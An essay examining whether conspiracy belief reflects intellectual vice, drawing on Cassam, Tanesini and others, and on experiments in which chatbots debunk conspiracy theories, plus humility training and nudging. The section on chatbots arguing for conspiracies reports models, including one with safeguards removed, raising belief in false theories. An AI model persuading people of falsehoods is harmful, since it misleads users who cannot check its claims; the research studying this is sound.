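In the vaccine paper, Cassam says that a genuine trait of gullibility should not be confined to certain sources. He called Oliver gullible in 2016, but by this reasoning, Oliver's trust in conspiracy websites shows poor judgement about 9/11 without establishing that he is gullible. In a note, Cassam says "mea culpa" for his past vice-charging, though he hopes at least some of his charges were not vicious.

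The earlier paper focuses on Oliver's character rather than his reasons. According to the later one, nobody can understand a believer without considering his reasons, which may look much better given his other assumptions. Anyone who met a real Oliver should therefore ask why he distrusts the engineers before calling him prejudiced.

But the vaccine paper offers only a partial defence of Oliver. A parent has to decide about a vaccine even if she is unsure, and she can refuse it without accepting any theory. Oliver has no such decision to make, and he is sure that government agents planted explosives. He also counts the experts' rebuttals as further evidence of a plot, which many hesitant parents do not do. The parents most like him are certain that the vaccine causes autism and treat every denial as part of a cover-up. Cassam allows that vice may explain some refusals of COVID-19 vaccines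 by people who believe conspiracy theories, if conspiracy thinking is a vice. The papers are compatible if the first describes one possible believer and the second warns against assuming that real believers are like him.

### When the charge wrongs the person

A false charge of vice can also do an injustice. Miranda Fricker defines an epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone as a knower. In her best-known example, from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a jury's racial prejudice leads it to disbelieve Tom Robinson, who is telling the truth. Hesitant parents do not fit this definition well, because those who think the vaccine causes autism are mistaken, so they have no knowledge on that point to share.

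Cassam therefore uses a broader notion, on which people can suffer an epistemic injustice if others treat them as less than full thinkers. Calling a parent gullible implies that she passively absorbed propaganda, when she may have spent months making up her mind. It also discourages the accuser from learning her point of view, because her supposed gullibility already seems to explain everything. The charge can thus obstruct knowledge of other people, so a habit of making such charges carelessly is itself a vice by Cassam's own definition. Cassam thinks the accuser may also be arrogant or overconfident about how well he understands other people.

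This argument works best for accusations of gullibility. Accusing someone of arrogance does not portray them as passive, since arrogant people make up their own minds too readily. The accusation may still be false, and it may stop the accuser from listening, but it does not deny that the person is thinking. The same is true of accusations of dogmatism.

Understanding why a person believes something does not require finding the belief reasonable. A historian can explain how the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery, came to seem credible to a frightened reader in 1920 without accepting any of its claims. Cassam raises the worry that trying to understand believers means treating their views as no worse than anyone else's, and leaves open whether some views are too bizarre to deserve such respect.

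### Blame for vices that people did not choose

Even if believers have the vices they are accused of, they may not be to blame for them. Oliver did not choose his vices and does not know he has them. In 2016, Cassam concluded that Oliver can be criticized for them but is not necessarily blameworthy, because he may be unable to help himself. On this view, people can be blamed for a vice only if they have some control over it, but they can be criticized for any vice that reflects badly on them.

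Cassam developed the view in his 2019 book. As Tanesini (2020) explains it in *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, people are seldom responsible for acquiring their vices, because character forms in childhood, but they are often responsible for keeping them, because they can change indirectly, through practice. For example, someone who doesn't listen can make a habit of repeating what others say in his own words. Not knowing about a vice excuses a person only if the ignorance is not his own fault. Oliver would have less of an excuse if his friends had told him for years that he never listened than if nobody had ever challenged him.

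Poor eyesight obstructs knowledge but does not reflect badly on a person, so an account of vice must explain what it means for a trait to do so. Cassam says that vices are part of who a person is. Tanesini considers this insufficient and adds the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that a trait belongs to someone's character if it shapes, and fits with, what they value and care about. Unlike short-sightedness, arrogance meets this condition.

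Battaly pressed this objection using implicit biases, which can affect the conduct of people who sincerely reject them. If such biases reflect badly on the people who have them, it is hard to see why poor eyesight does not. If they don't, Cassam cannot blame anyone for them, because he holds that people deserve blame only for what reflects badly on them. Tanesini suggests that he drop this restriction, so that people could be blameworthy for thinking that is out of character. *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice* (Klijnman 2025) replies instead that implicit bias is not a vice but is still conduct for which people are responsible. Both replies allow blame for people who do not have a vicious character. For example, a usually careful woman who forwards a story accusing a bereaved father of being an actor has done something wrong, even if she never does it again.

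Tanesini sets aside the question of control and asks what people are doing when they call someone arrogant. Sometimes they hold him up as a warning to others, which makes sense whether or not he can change. Sometimes they demand a response, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of harm. Only a demand that he change assumes that he can. On this view, people can be responsible for vices that they did not choose and cannot see.

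Even if someone is responsible for a vice, it does not follow that others should blame him. Tanesini (2024), in *Precis*, urges caution because motives are so hard to know that any charge of vice runs a serious risk of being false. Accusers may also be hypocrites. In her review of Cassam's book, Tanesini adds that it is inappropriate to blame someone for a vice that one would probably have acquired in his position. This may apply to many conspiracy believers if Levy is right about how much their surroundings mislead them. Kidd (2016), in *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice*, likewise argues that few people live in the conditions they need to become responsible thinkers.

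Tanesini thinks that people are not fully answerable for their vices, meaning that others cannot fully expect them to justify themselves, because a vice impairs the judgement they would need to do so. An awkward consequence is that a doctor who has decided that Dana is dogmatic may stop asking for her reasons, which would be his best way of finding out if he is wrong about her.

### When both sides make the same accusation

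Conspiracy theorists often say that their critics are the closed-minded ones. Kidd describes a similar exchange about climate change, in which a British minister called deniers "dogmatic and blinkered", while the US senator Jim Inhofe accused climate scientists of arrogance for claiming to make accurate long-term predictions. Kidd thinks a charge of vice is effective only if both sides accept the definition of the vice. If "dogmatism" means irrational resistance to the authority of science, Inhofe will reject the charge because it assumes what he disputes. Kidd also argues that critics and their targets are least likely to agree on definitions in the disputes most likely to produce charges of vice.

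This limits what an accusation can achieve but does not make it false. If people could escape a charge by rejecting its terms, the most dogmatic would escape most easily. Defining dogmatism as an unwillingness to take relevant evidence and alternatives seriously works better than Kidd's example, because Inhofe could accept that definition. The two sides would then disagree about which evidence is relevant.

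Cassam denies that Oliver and his critics are "in the same boat", but he assumes who is right about the towers, so his reason cannot persuade Oliver. A neutral test would have to look at how each side behaves without assuming which is correct.

One such test is to ask both sides, before they look at the evidence, what would change their minds. Dana might say she would give up her theory if unvaccinated children developed autism just as often. Her doctor might say he would reconsider if studies in several countries found more autism among vaccinated children. They could then look at the studies together. If the results went against Dana and she decided the researchers were in on the plot, she would fail a test she had set herself. A critic who knows no engineering can also take the test, by saying what would make him stop trusting the engineers.

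Another test is whether people hold themselves to the standards they apply to others. Harris in effect applied this test to conspiracy theorists when he argued that their distrust undermines their own theories, but it is just as fair to apply it to their critics. A critic who dismisses a website because its owner profits from it should also ask who paid for the studies he prefers.

Believers and skeptics both make mistakes, and some people admit them more readily than others. Piovarchy (2023) argues in *Vice epistemology, norm-maintenance and epistemic evasiveness* that this readiness matters for understanding how epistemic vices obstruct knowledge. People who dismissed mass surveillance by the NSA as a conspiracy theory had a mistake to admit after Snowden's disclosures, as Wakefield's supporters did after *The Lancet* retracted his paper.

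These tests can show who is handling the evidence badly, but not whether a theory is true. Dana could pass all of them and still be wrong about the vaccine if she had not yet seen the studies. Her doctor could fail them all and still be right if he had learned the correct answer in medical school and never thought about it again. They could also both fail, and then each would be right to accuse the other of handling the evidence badly.

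## Correcting beliefs with evidence

Researchers can test the charge that conspiracy believers are dogmatic by giving them good evidence against their theories. If dogmatism sustains most conspiracy beliefs, that evidence should rarely change believers' minds, and any doubts it raises should soon fade.

The test is fair only if the evidence addresses the believer's own reasons. Oliver could ignore a leaflet about the temperature of burning jet fuel without being dogmatic, because it doesn't address his point about explosive residue. Two believers in the same theory may have different reasons, and few people know enough to answer them all. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come much closer because they are trained on an enormous amount of text on almost every subject.

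### Arguing with a chatbot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more.

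Some participants were then randomly assigned to a three-round conversation in which the model, which had been given their reasons for believing the theory, tried to persuade them that it was false. The others talked to the model about American medicine, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again. The control group matters because people who start with high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between.

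In the first of the two main experiments, belief fell by 21% from its starting level among people who argued with the model about their theory, compared with 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. Of those who argued with the model, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. In the second experiment, belief fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the control group, a difference of 12.3 points.

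The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief at two months was almost the same as just after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if they had all gone back to their original belief, the difference from the control group would be 12.7 points. The lasting change counts against dogmatism more than the immediate fall does, because the participants had presumably gone back to their usual websites and friends and still did not return to their old level of belief.

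Belief also fell among strong believers, though by less. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, it fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the usual effect. Among the tenth of participants who most readily endorsed other conspiracy theories, the difference was 9.1 points.

The model's arguments also seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims true and one misleading. Belief did not fall among the 1.2% of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments, but this group was too small to show much.

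In 2026 *Science* warned readers about the data in the paper it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers issued a correction in September 2026 with *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The correction reduces the sample from 2,190 believers to 2,044 but still finds that belief fell by about 20% and that the fall persisted for two months. The figures in points given above are the original ones, so the corrected values may differ somewhat. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

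The method has also worked on theories that believers might have political or personal reasons to defend. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The conversations lowered their confidence in the claims more than a statement that the claim was wrong, and confidence fell most among the strongest election deniers. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short conversations with a chatbot also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, though it had reason to think prejudice would make these unusually hard to debunk.

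### Which part of the conversation does the work

A chatbot that argues with someone supplies facts, but it is also polite, tireless and apparently neutral. To find out which of these features matter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in each version of the first experiment, which included 1,290 believers.

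| Change to the original conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The model informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The sentence that participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
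| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| The model tries to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. When the model could not use evidence, its replies still called the theory false but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. These replies had about a third of the usual effect. If believers mainly wanted comfort, a sympathetic chatbot should have done better than that, though sympathy from a chatbot may comfort people less than sympathy from a friend.

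The other differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The groups were large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a friendly tone might still add a little. Removing the evidence also removed the sources and much of the precision, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

In the second experiment, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, 903 believers had the full conversation, read a single message the model had written in answer to their reasons, or talked about something else. The single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. Most of the persuasion therefore doesn't depend on back-and-forth or on gradually wearing people down.

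If chatbots reduce conspiracy belief by presenting evidence, they should be less persuasive when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 people in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Conversations about the event lowered their belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than conversations about something else, about half the effect found for older theories. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often advised people to wait for them.

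A third group in each experiment read a list of the known facts, which lowered belief by only about one point more than an irrelevant conversation did. The chatbot had much the same facts, but it could apply them to each person's own suspicions.

The conversations had mixed effects on what people thought about later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had earlier argued with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this incident. People who had argued with it about Kirk's murder scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but they were no less suspicious of an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. The conversations may therefore change one belief without much changing the habits of thought behind it.

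### Whether it matters who is arguing

Some explanations of conspiracy belief centre on trust and suggest that an argument's source should matter as well as its content. A chatbot belongs to no party and has no patients or voters, so believers might accept arguments from it that they would reject from a person.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups were talking to GPT-4o, and their conspiracy beliefs fell equally. Only 45% of the second group clearly believed the "expert" was human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, conclude in *Chatbots reduce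 health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI, not because of it.

These findings bear on arrogance as well as trust. Tanesini says people with superbia treat discussions as contests. If many believers do the same, they should have resisted more when the researchers called the conversation a debate, or when a human expert seemed to be winning it, but on average they did not. However, the conversation was private, and a person loses much less status by admitting a mistake to an anonymous stranger on a website than to nephews and nieces at dinner.

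When people named no conspiracy theory, Boissin and colleagues asked them for another belief that experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence started at about 84 in both groups, but it fell by 5 points for these beliefs and by 10 for conspiracy theories. The groups may have differed in other ways, because people's own answers determined which group they joined. Still, the larger drop suggests that conspiracy believers are not especially closed-minded compared with people who hold other poorly supported beliefs.

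Trust still makes some difference. *Just the Facts*, which combined three experiments with 2,594 people, found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who had been led to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's existing beliefs biased their reactions to an automated fact-checker.

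This may explain why the chatbot results look better than we would expect from Porter's argument for attacking a manipulator's credibility. Porter's InfoWars listener, Beth, distrusts the BBC, but she may have no opinion of a chatbot in a survey. If her host began warning her about chatbots, she would probably distrust them too.

### Chatbots that argue for the conspiracy

Chatbots can also persuade people to believe falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects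 in both directions. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

True claims had some advantages over false ones. Sixteen percent of people who heard the case against a theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against remained about as effective. Correcting the false claims in a second conversation also reversed their effect, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start.

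When asked to argue for a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

These participants were undecided, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could make committed believers more certain. But they do change what the debunking results mean, because the participants were open to evidence, or to what looked like evidence, but were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Participants had little chance to check the claims, since the model made about a dozen relevant ones in each conversation. A critic could call this gullibility, but would have to explain what a careful layperson should have done instead.

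### Fact-checks, advance warnings and majority opinion

Older methods have had less success. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions did not change conspiracy beliefs. The most effective ones taught critical thinking or put people in an analytical frame of mind. Later reviews have not been much more encouraging. *Fighting fire with fire*, a study of advance warnings, describes the evidence as "modest and mixed" and says that prompts to think analytically have had limited effects or have worked only in some contexts.

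Researchers often compare such methods by effect size, the change in belief divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Costello and colleagues reported effect sizes of 1.15 and 0.79 for their chatbot in 2024, and cited an average of 0.16 from 273 earlier results. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage because the study kept only people who rated a theory at 50 or more, which narrowed the spread of ratings and so raised the effect size. The 16.8-point fall in belief is 1.15 times a spread of about 15 points. With non-believers included, the spread might be 30, and the same fall would give an effect size of 0.56. That is still much larger than 0.16, and the chatbot had the harder task, because many earlier studies tested their arguments on people who did not already believe the theory.

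Fact-checks usually address a claim rather than the reader's reasons for believing it. Researchers disagree about how well they work, even for scientific claims in general. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science did not succeed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Neither result would settle the question for conspiracy theories, because believers may see a fact-checker who contradicts them as part of the plot.

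Inoculation, or "prebunking", means warning people about a misleading claim before they meet it, often by showing them a weakened version of the claim along with its refutation. Like a vaccine, it is meant for people who do not yet hold the belief, so even perfect results would be little evidence about whether existing believers are dogmatic. Its value also depends on whether the speaker deserves trust, as with a radio host who warns listeners about newspapers.

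Another approach is to tell believers how few people agree with them, since most of them think they are in the majority. *Fighting fire with fire* reports that appeals to majority opinion may be somewhat persuasive, though most of the research covers only particular groups. Such an appeal should work best on people who believe a theory partly because they think everyone else does. Dana blames the vaccine because of what she saw happen to her son, so an opinion poll would give her little reason to reconsider.

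### Doubts about rational debunking

In *Conspiratorial Beliefs and Epistemic Agency*, a talk in Vienna, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2025) doubts that facts and arguments can do as much as debunkers hope. She starts by observing that attempts to debunk conspiracy beliefs with evidence usually fail. She then takes up the phrase "reason supremacism" from the Italian writer Roberto Bui, who publishes as Wu Ming 1. Bui uses it to accuse debunkers of having faith that whoever is rational enough will always win.

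Dutilh Novaes argues that believers weigh counter-evidence against higher-order evidence, and she does not conclude that they are simply irrational. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how far to trust a piece of evidence or one's own judgement of it. Suppose Dana belongs to a group of parents who distrust a vaccine and seem honest and well informed. If a stranger gives her an argument she cannot answer, she may reasonably suspect that somebody in the group could answer it, so she would not be dogmatic even though she would be wrong about the vaccine. Dutilh Novaes also thinks that believers want enchanting stories that make sense of their experiences, as well as facts, and that many conspiracy theories are structured rather like games.

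The chatbot experiments weaken her starting point, because tailored evidence often succeeded in them, but they fit her account of higher-order evidence better. *Just the Facts* asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than in the control group, compared with about 13 points for participants as a whole. The statistical test found no reliable link between agreement and the size of the effect, so this is at most a hint that agreement matters. Her point about enchantment remains untested, because the chatbot that had to do without evidence told stories about mistaken beliefs rather than offering a better story than the conspiracy theory's.

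### What persuasion shows about dogmatism

If the vice account claims that most believers in conspiracy theories are closed to evidence, these experiments refute it for the kind of people who took part. A belief sustained by dogmatism alone should not change in a few minutes. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 23% of those who had the full conversation went from thinking their theory was probably true to thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

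A more modest version of the account is still plausible, because the averages include people whose belief did not fall. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, 1,058 people outside the no-evidence group explained their reaction to the chatbot, and 474 of them (45%) had not lowered their rating. Some of the 474 may have been dogmatic. Others complained that the chatbot's case lacked depth or evidence, or that it seemed biased, and some of them may have been right.

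Even participants who lowered their belief may have lowered it too little. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If those ratings were one person's probabilities, Bayes' theorem would imply that the person treated the conversation as evidence about twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. A good rebuttal of a theory as well refuted as the faked moon landing should count for much more. Evidence ten times as likely if the theory was false would have lowered belief to about 29. But believers who cannot check what a chatbot tells them have good reason to discount it, because chatbots can argue almost as well for false claims. The small drop in belief is therefore only weak evidence of epistemic vice.

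The most direct test of the trait comes from the first experiment of 2024. About twelve days after the conversation, participants answered a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which asked, for example, whether their beliefs mattered more than evidence against them. People who scored one standard deviation below average, and so were more dogmatic in the philosophers' sense, lowered their belief by 12.2 points more than the control group. From the trend, the researchers estimated a difference of about 16 points for average scorers and 20 for people one standard deviation above. These figures suggest that dogmatism reduces persuasion but doesn't prevent it. However, one of the researchers' statistical tests barely favoured a link between open-mindedness and persuasion over no link, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded may have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards.

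Many believers, then, may never have heard a good rebuttal. If so, one might expect people who had already heard many counter-arguments to change their beliefs less, because the chatbot would tell them little that was new. They changed their beliefs just as much. The explanation could still hold if the arguments they had heard were poor, since that question measured how many they had heard, not how good they were. People who said that earlier counter-arguments had been weak changed their beliefs less than others. They may have been good judges who expected little from another critic, or they may have been dogmatic and found every counter-argument weak. A questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two.

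The people who did not take part matter most to the vice account. All the volunteers in these studies were willing to do online surveys for pay, and those in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than Americans in general. They signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, so the topic did not deter the most committed believers, though distrust of universities might have. In 2024, Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, and did not know whether it would persuade people active in conspiracy groups. Some volunteers also left once the conversation had begun. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of those in the full conversation dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the control group and 0.8% of those who read a single message.

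Payment also removes one of the main ways a dogmatic person protects a belief, which is to avoid contrary evidence. Munro's flat-Earther Brian never reads what the astronomer suggests. If a survey company paid him to read it, he might find it convincing, and an experimenter would record him as responsive to evidence, even though he avoids it when left to himself. The experiments show how believers respond when given a good rebuttal, but dogmatism may have most of its effect earlier, when they decide what to read.

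Researchers could study that earlier stage by recruiting people on conspiracy forums and letting each person choose between arguing about the theory and doing an equally well-paid task on another subject. They could then pay a random half of those who refused the argument to have it anyway. If the refusers changed their minds as much as the volunteers, that would suggest they had been resisting correction mainly by avoiding evidence. If they hardly changed their minds, that would be better evidence of dogmatism than any questionnaire has yet provided, unless they had refused because they had already heard the same rebuttal many times.

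## Changing character or changing the surroundings

Paying people to hear a rebuttal can get them to listen without making them less dogmatic. Those who attribute conspiracy belief to intellectual vice can likewise try to change either people's character or their surroundings, since a personal fault can sometimes be managed without changing the person. A short-sighted pupil can get glasses, or her teacher can move her to the front row. An outside cause may also call for a change in the person. If a radio host has made his listeners arrogant, taking him off the air may come too late to help them, and they may need training. The choice of remedy therefore depends on the diagnosis, but also on what people can change, how much effort and money it would take, and what side effects it would have.

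### Why the people who need training avoid it

Changing through practice, as Cassam proposes, requires people to notice the vice first, and Tanesini's *Teaching Virtue* (2016) explains why that is hard. She describes a man who values his mathematical ability because it makes him feel good about himself. He forgets his failures, plays up his successes, and may switch to a supposedly harder task when he can't solve a problem, so he rarely has to face the evidence against his high opinion of himself.

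According to *The Future of Evidence-Based Temperance Interventions*, people are also less bothered by thinking they lack humility than by thinking they are unforgiving, which helps explain why few researchers have developed humility training. Oliver already thinks he is searching for the truth, so he would see no reason to sign up for it.

Schools can reach people who would never volunteer, but Tanesini doubts the two usual methods, explaining the virtues and holding up admirable people as examples. Research on persuasion suggests people weigh an argument properly only if they already want accurate beliefs. Others go by cues, such as the length of the message or the attractiveness of the speaker. Examples can even do harm. An arrogant student who hears about an open-minded scientist looks for similarities and congratulates himself on being open-minded too. A student with a low opinion of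 himself looks for differences and gives up.

Tanesini predicts this from general research on how people compare themselves with others, not from observing arrogant students. She also sets aside two other methods, practising virtuous behaviour and growing up in a community that encourages it, which may not have the same drawbacks.

### Making people feel secure

Tanesini proposes self-affirmation, in which people choose the values that matter most to them from a list and explain in writing why they hold them. If arrogant people are defending a fragile self-esteem, boosting their sense of worth should make them less defensive. She sees the exercise as a way to make people more receptive to teaching, not as a substitute for it.

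In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Tanesini and colleagues tested the idea on 303 people, mostly students. Some wrote about their most important value and others about drinks they liked or disliked. They then debated university tuition fees in small groups for up to 15 minutes. Linguists who did not know who had written what scored the speakers' humility, giving credit for engaging with other people's points and deducting it for words such as "obviously" or for merely agreeing. Those who had written about their values scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. About 61% of them scored above the other group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the exercise had no effect.

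The effect is small, and the researchers looked for it only in the debate that followed. The exercise did not make people any better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The theory behind it predicted that people with defensive self-esteem, who rate themselves highly but score low on indirect tests of self-esteem, would be the least humble, but they were not. Students are also less threatened by a debate about tuition fees than Dana would be by the suggestion that she has misunderstood her own child's illness. The researchers did not measure conspiracy belief.

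Another approach is to strengthen people's sense of control, since powerless people tend to believe more conspiracy theories. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, researchers manipulated people's sense of control in four studies and found little evidence that this affected belief. In one study, the low-control group averaged 3.27 on the belief scale and a neutral group averaged 3.31. These results give little reason to expect much from similar exercises elsewhere, though brief laboratory exercises cannot show what a secure job would do for Dana.

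### Teaching humility and critical thinking

Testing people's knowledge may make them slightly humbler. In *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues (2025) asked 828 Italians to rate their own intellectual humility. Two weeks later, the participants took short knowledge tests and rated themselves again. Their average rating rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100, an increase of about 0.07 standard deviations. The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether the tests caused the increase.

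Other exercises have done no better. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Interventions to Promote Intellectual Humility*, students tried one of two writing exercises or practised looking at themselves from a distance. None of the three groups ended up significantly humbler than a control group. Longer guided exercises may do more, since at least one has raised humility scores for two weeks. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more virtue, because people can learn to describe themselves as humble. *Developing intellectual humility* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes humility as a trait that psychologists describe from humility as a virtue that people ought to have.

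Real gains in humility might also do little to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Bowes and Fazio found a correlation of −0.15 between humility and belief in misinformation. If we generously assume that humility causes all of that correlation, and that training raises humility by 0.27 standard deviations, as in the debate experiment, belief should fall by about 0.04 standard deviations. That is a little over one point on a 100-point scale where the standard deviation is typically 30 points, whereas the chatbot conversations of Costello and colleagues lowered belief by 12 to 17 points.

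Humility may reduce false beliefs mainly by changing what people read. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied people who held false beliefs about vaccine risks or thought the 2020 US election was rigged. The humbler ones looked at more information opposing their beliefs, and those who did so were more likely to move away from them. Humility did not directly predict a change of mind. It would therefore help only where good opposing information is available.

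Bowes and Fazio use the example of Justin to illustrate humility. Justin, a QAnon believer, went to Washington for the rally of 6 January 2021 but left as the mob reached the steps of the Capitol, wondering "did I just get duped?" His character may have helped him doubt, but he had also just seen new evidence.

Lessons in critical thinking have a better record with conspiracy beliefs. University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories* (2025) describes the first study to compare methods directly, in which the training helped but many established programmes had no effect or made things worse. Scientific American reports that one of the largest effects in an earlier review came from a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience. PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* describes a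 further study in which the benefits of training came largely from gains in open-minded thinking.

Vice theorists can claim some support from that last result. But lessons in reasoning also help people who never had a vice and did not know how to judge evidence, like Dolin's young man who has just escaped a dogmatic upbringing. The psychologist Karen Douglas warned in the Scientific American article that many of these studies do not check whether the effects last.

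### Telling people that they are arrogant

A more direct approach is to tell believers what is wrong with them. Tanesini's 2024 summary of her book cites evidence, collected by Mark Alfano, that accusing people of a vice tends to make them worse. We would expect this from her account of arrogance, because an accusation threatens the self-esteem that the arrogant person is protecting. But the evidence concerns vice in general, and conspiracy believers might respond differently. One way to find out, suggested by Callahan's account of arrogance, is to give believers the same evidence with or without a remark about their poor reasoning.

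Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, thinks blame can do some good if its purpose is to discourage future closed-mindedness. Blame seems more likely to do this when it comes from a friend whose good opinion matters to the person than when it comes from a stranger online. A quiz has the advantage that people can discover gaps in their knowledge without anyone accusing them.

### Nudging

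Measures that don't try to change character avoid these difficulties. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, steers people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. An epistemic nudge steers their beliefs. In Meehan's example, Harry reads only unreliable news websites, so his flatmate leaves balanced news programmes on the television and offers him a discount on a trustworthy newspaper.

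Meehan objects that such nudges hide a vice without removing it, much as bubble wrap protects a vase that is still fragile. Harry will go back to his websites once the nudging stops. This is a good objection to nudging as a cure for vice, but as long as the flatmate can keep nudging him, Harry will know more about the world, whether or not his character has improved.

Michigan tried something similar by requiring parents who wanted to exempt their children from vaccination to attend an education session at the local health department. Meehan reports that exemptions fell by 39% across the state compared with 2014, and by 60% around Detroit. Some parents may have changed their minds, but others probably just wanted to avoid the trip. The fall does not show that parents became less dogmatic, or even that they came to believe vaccines were safe.

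Nudging is also paternalistic, because it interferes with people's thinking for their own good, often without asking them. Meehan adds that constant nudging could make people epistemically lazy through lack of practice. This worry applies more to nudges that exploit biases than to Michigan's classes, which presumably gave parents reasons.

The philosopher Kengo Miyazono defends a milder kind of nudge. A nudge is justifiable if it makes people more likely to believe something true and no more likely to believe it irrationally. Under this approach, a health service could emphasise how many lives a vaccine saves but would not withhold information about rare side effects. This limit matters especially for conspiracy believers, because a parent who discovered that officials had hidden a side effect would have found a real cover-up. Meehan replies that gentle nudges are too weak to shift an ingrained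 vice, which seems right.

D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, ran a randomised trial and found that people could be nudged to write humbler posts on a range of contentious political topics. People can write more humbly without giving up a belief, but humbler posts might make it easier for members of opposing parties to hear each other.

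### Sending officials in disguise

Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule made a much more intrusive proposal in 2009. They thought many believers had a "crippled epistemology", meaning that these people relied on very few sources of information. This diagnosis concerns people's sources more than their character. Their remedy was "cognitive infiltration", in which government officials would join conspiracist groups, anonymously or under false identities, and plant doubts about the theories.

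Coady's (2018) *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* accuses the two of equivocating. They admit that some conspiracy theories are true and justified, and say they will consider only the false, harmful and unjustified ones, but then write as if all were false. They also assume that the government is well motivated. Coady answers that people value an open society because governments are not always well motivated, particularly when they act in secret. He adds that their plan appears to break American laws against covert propaganda.

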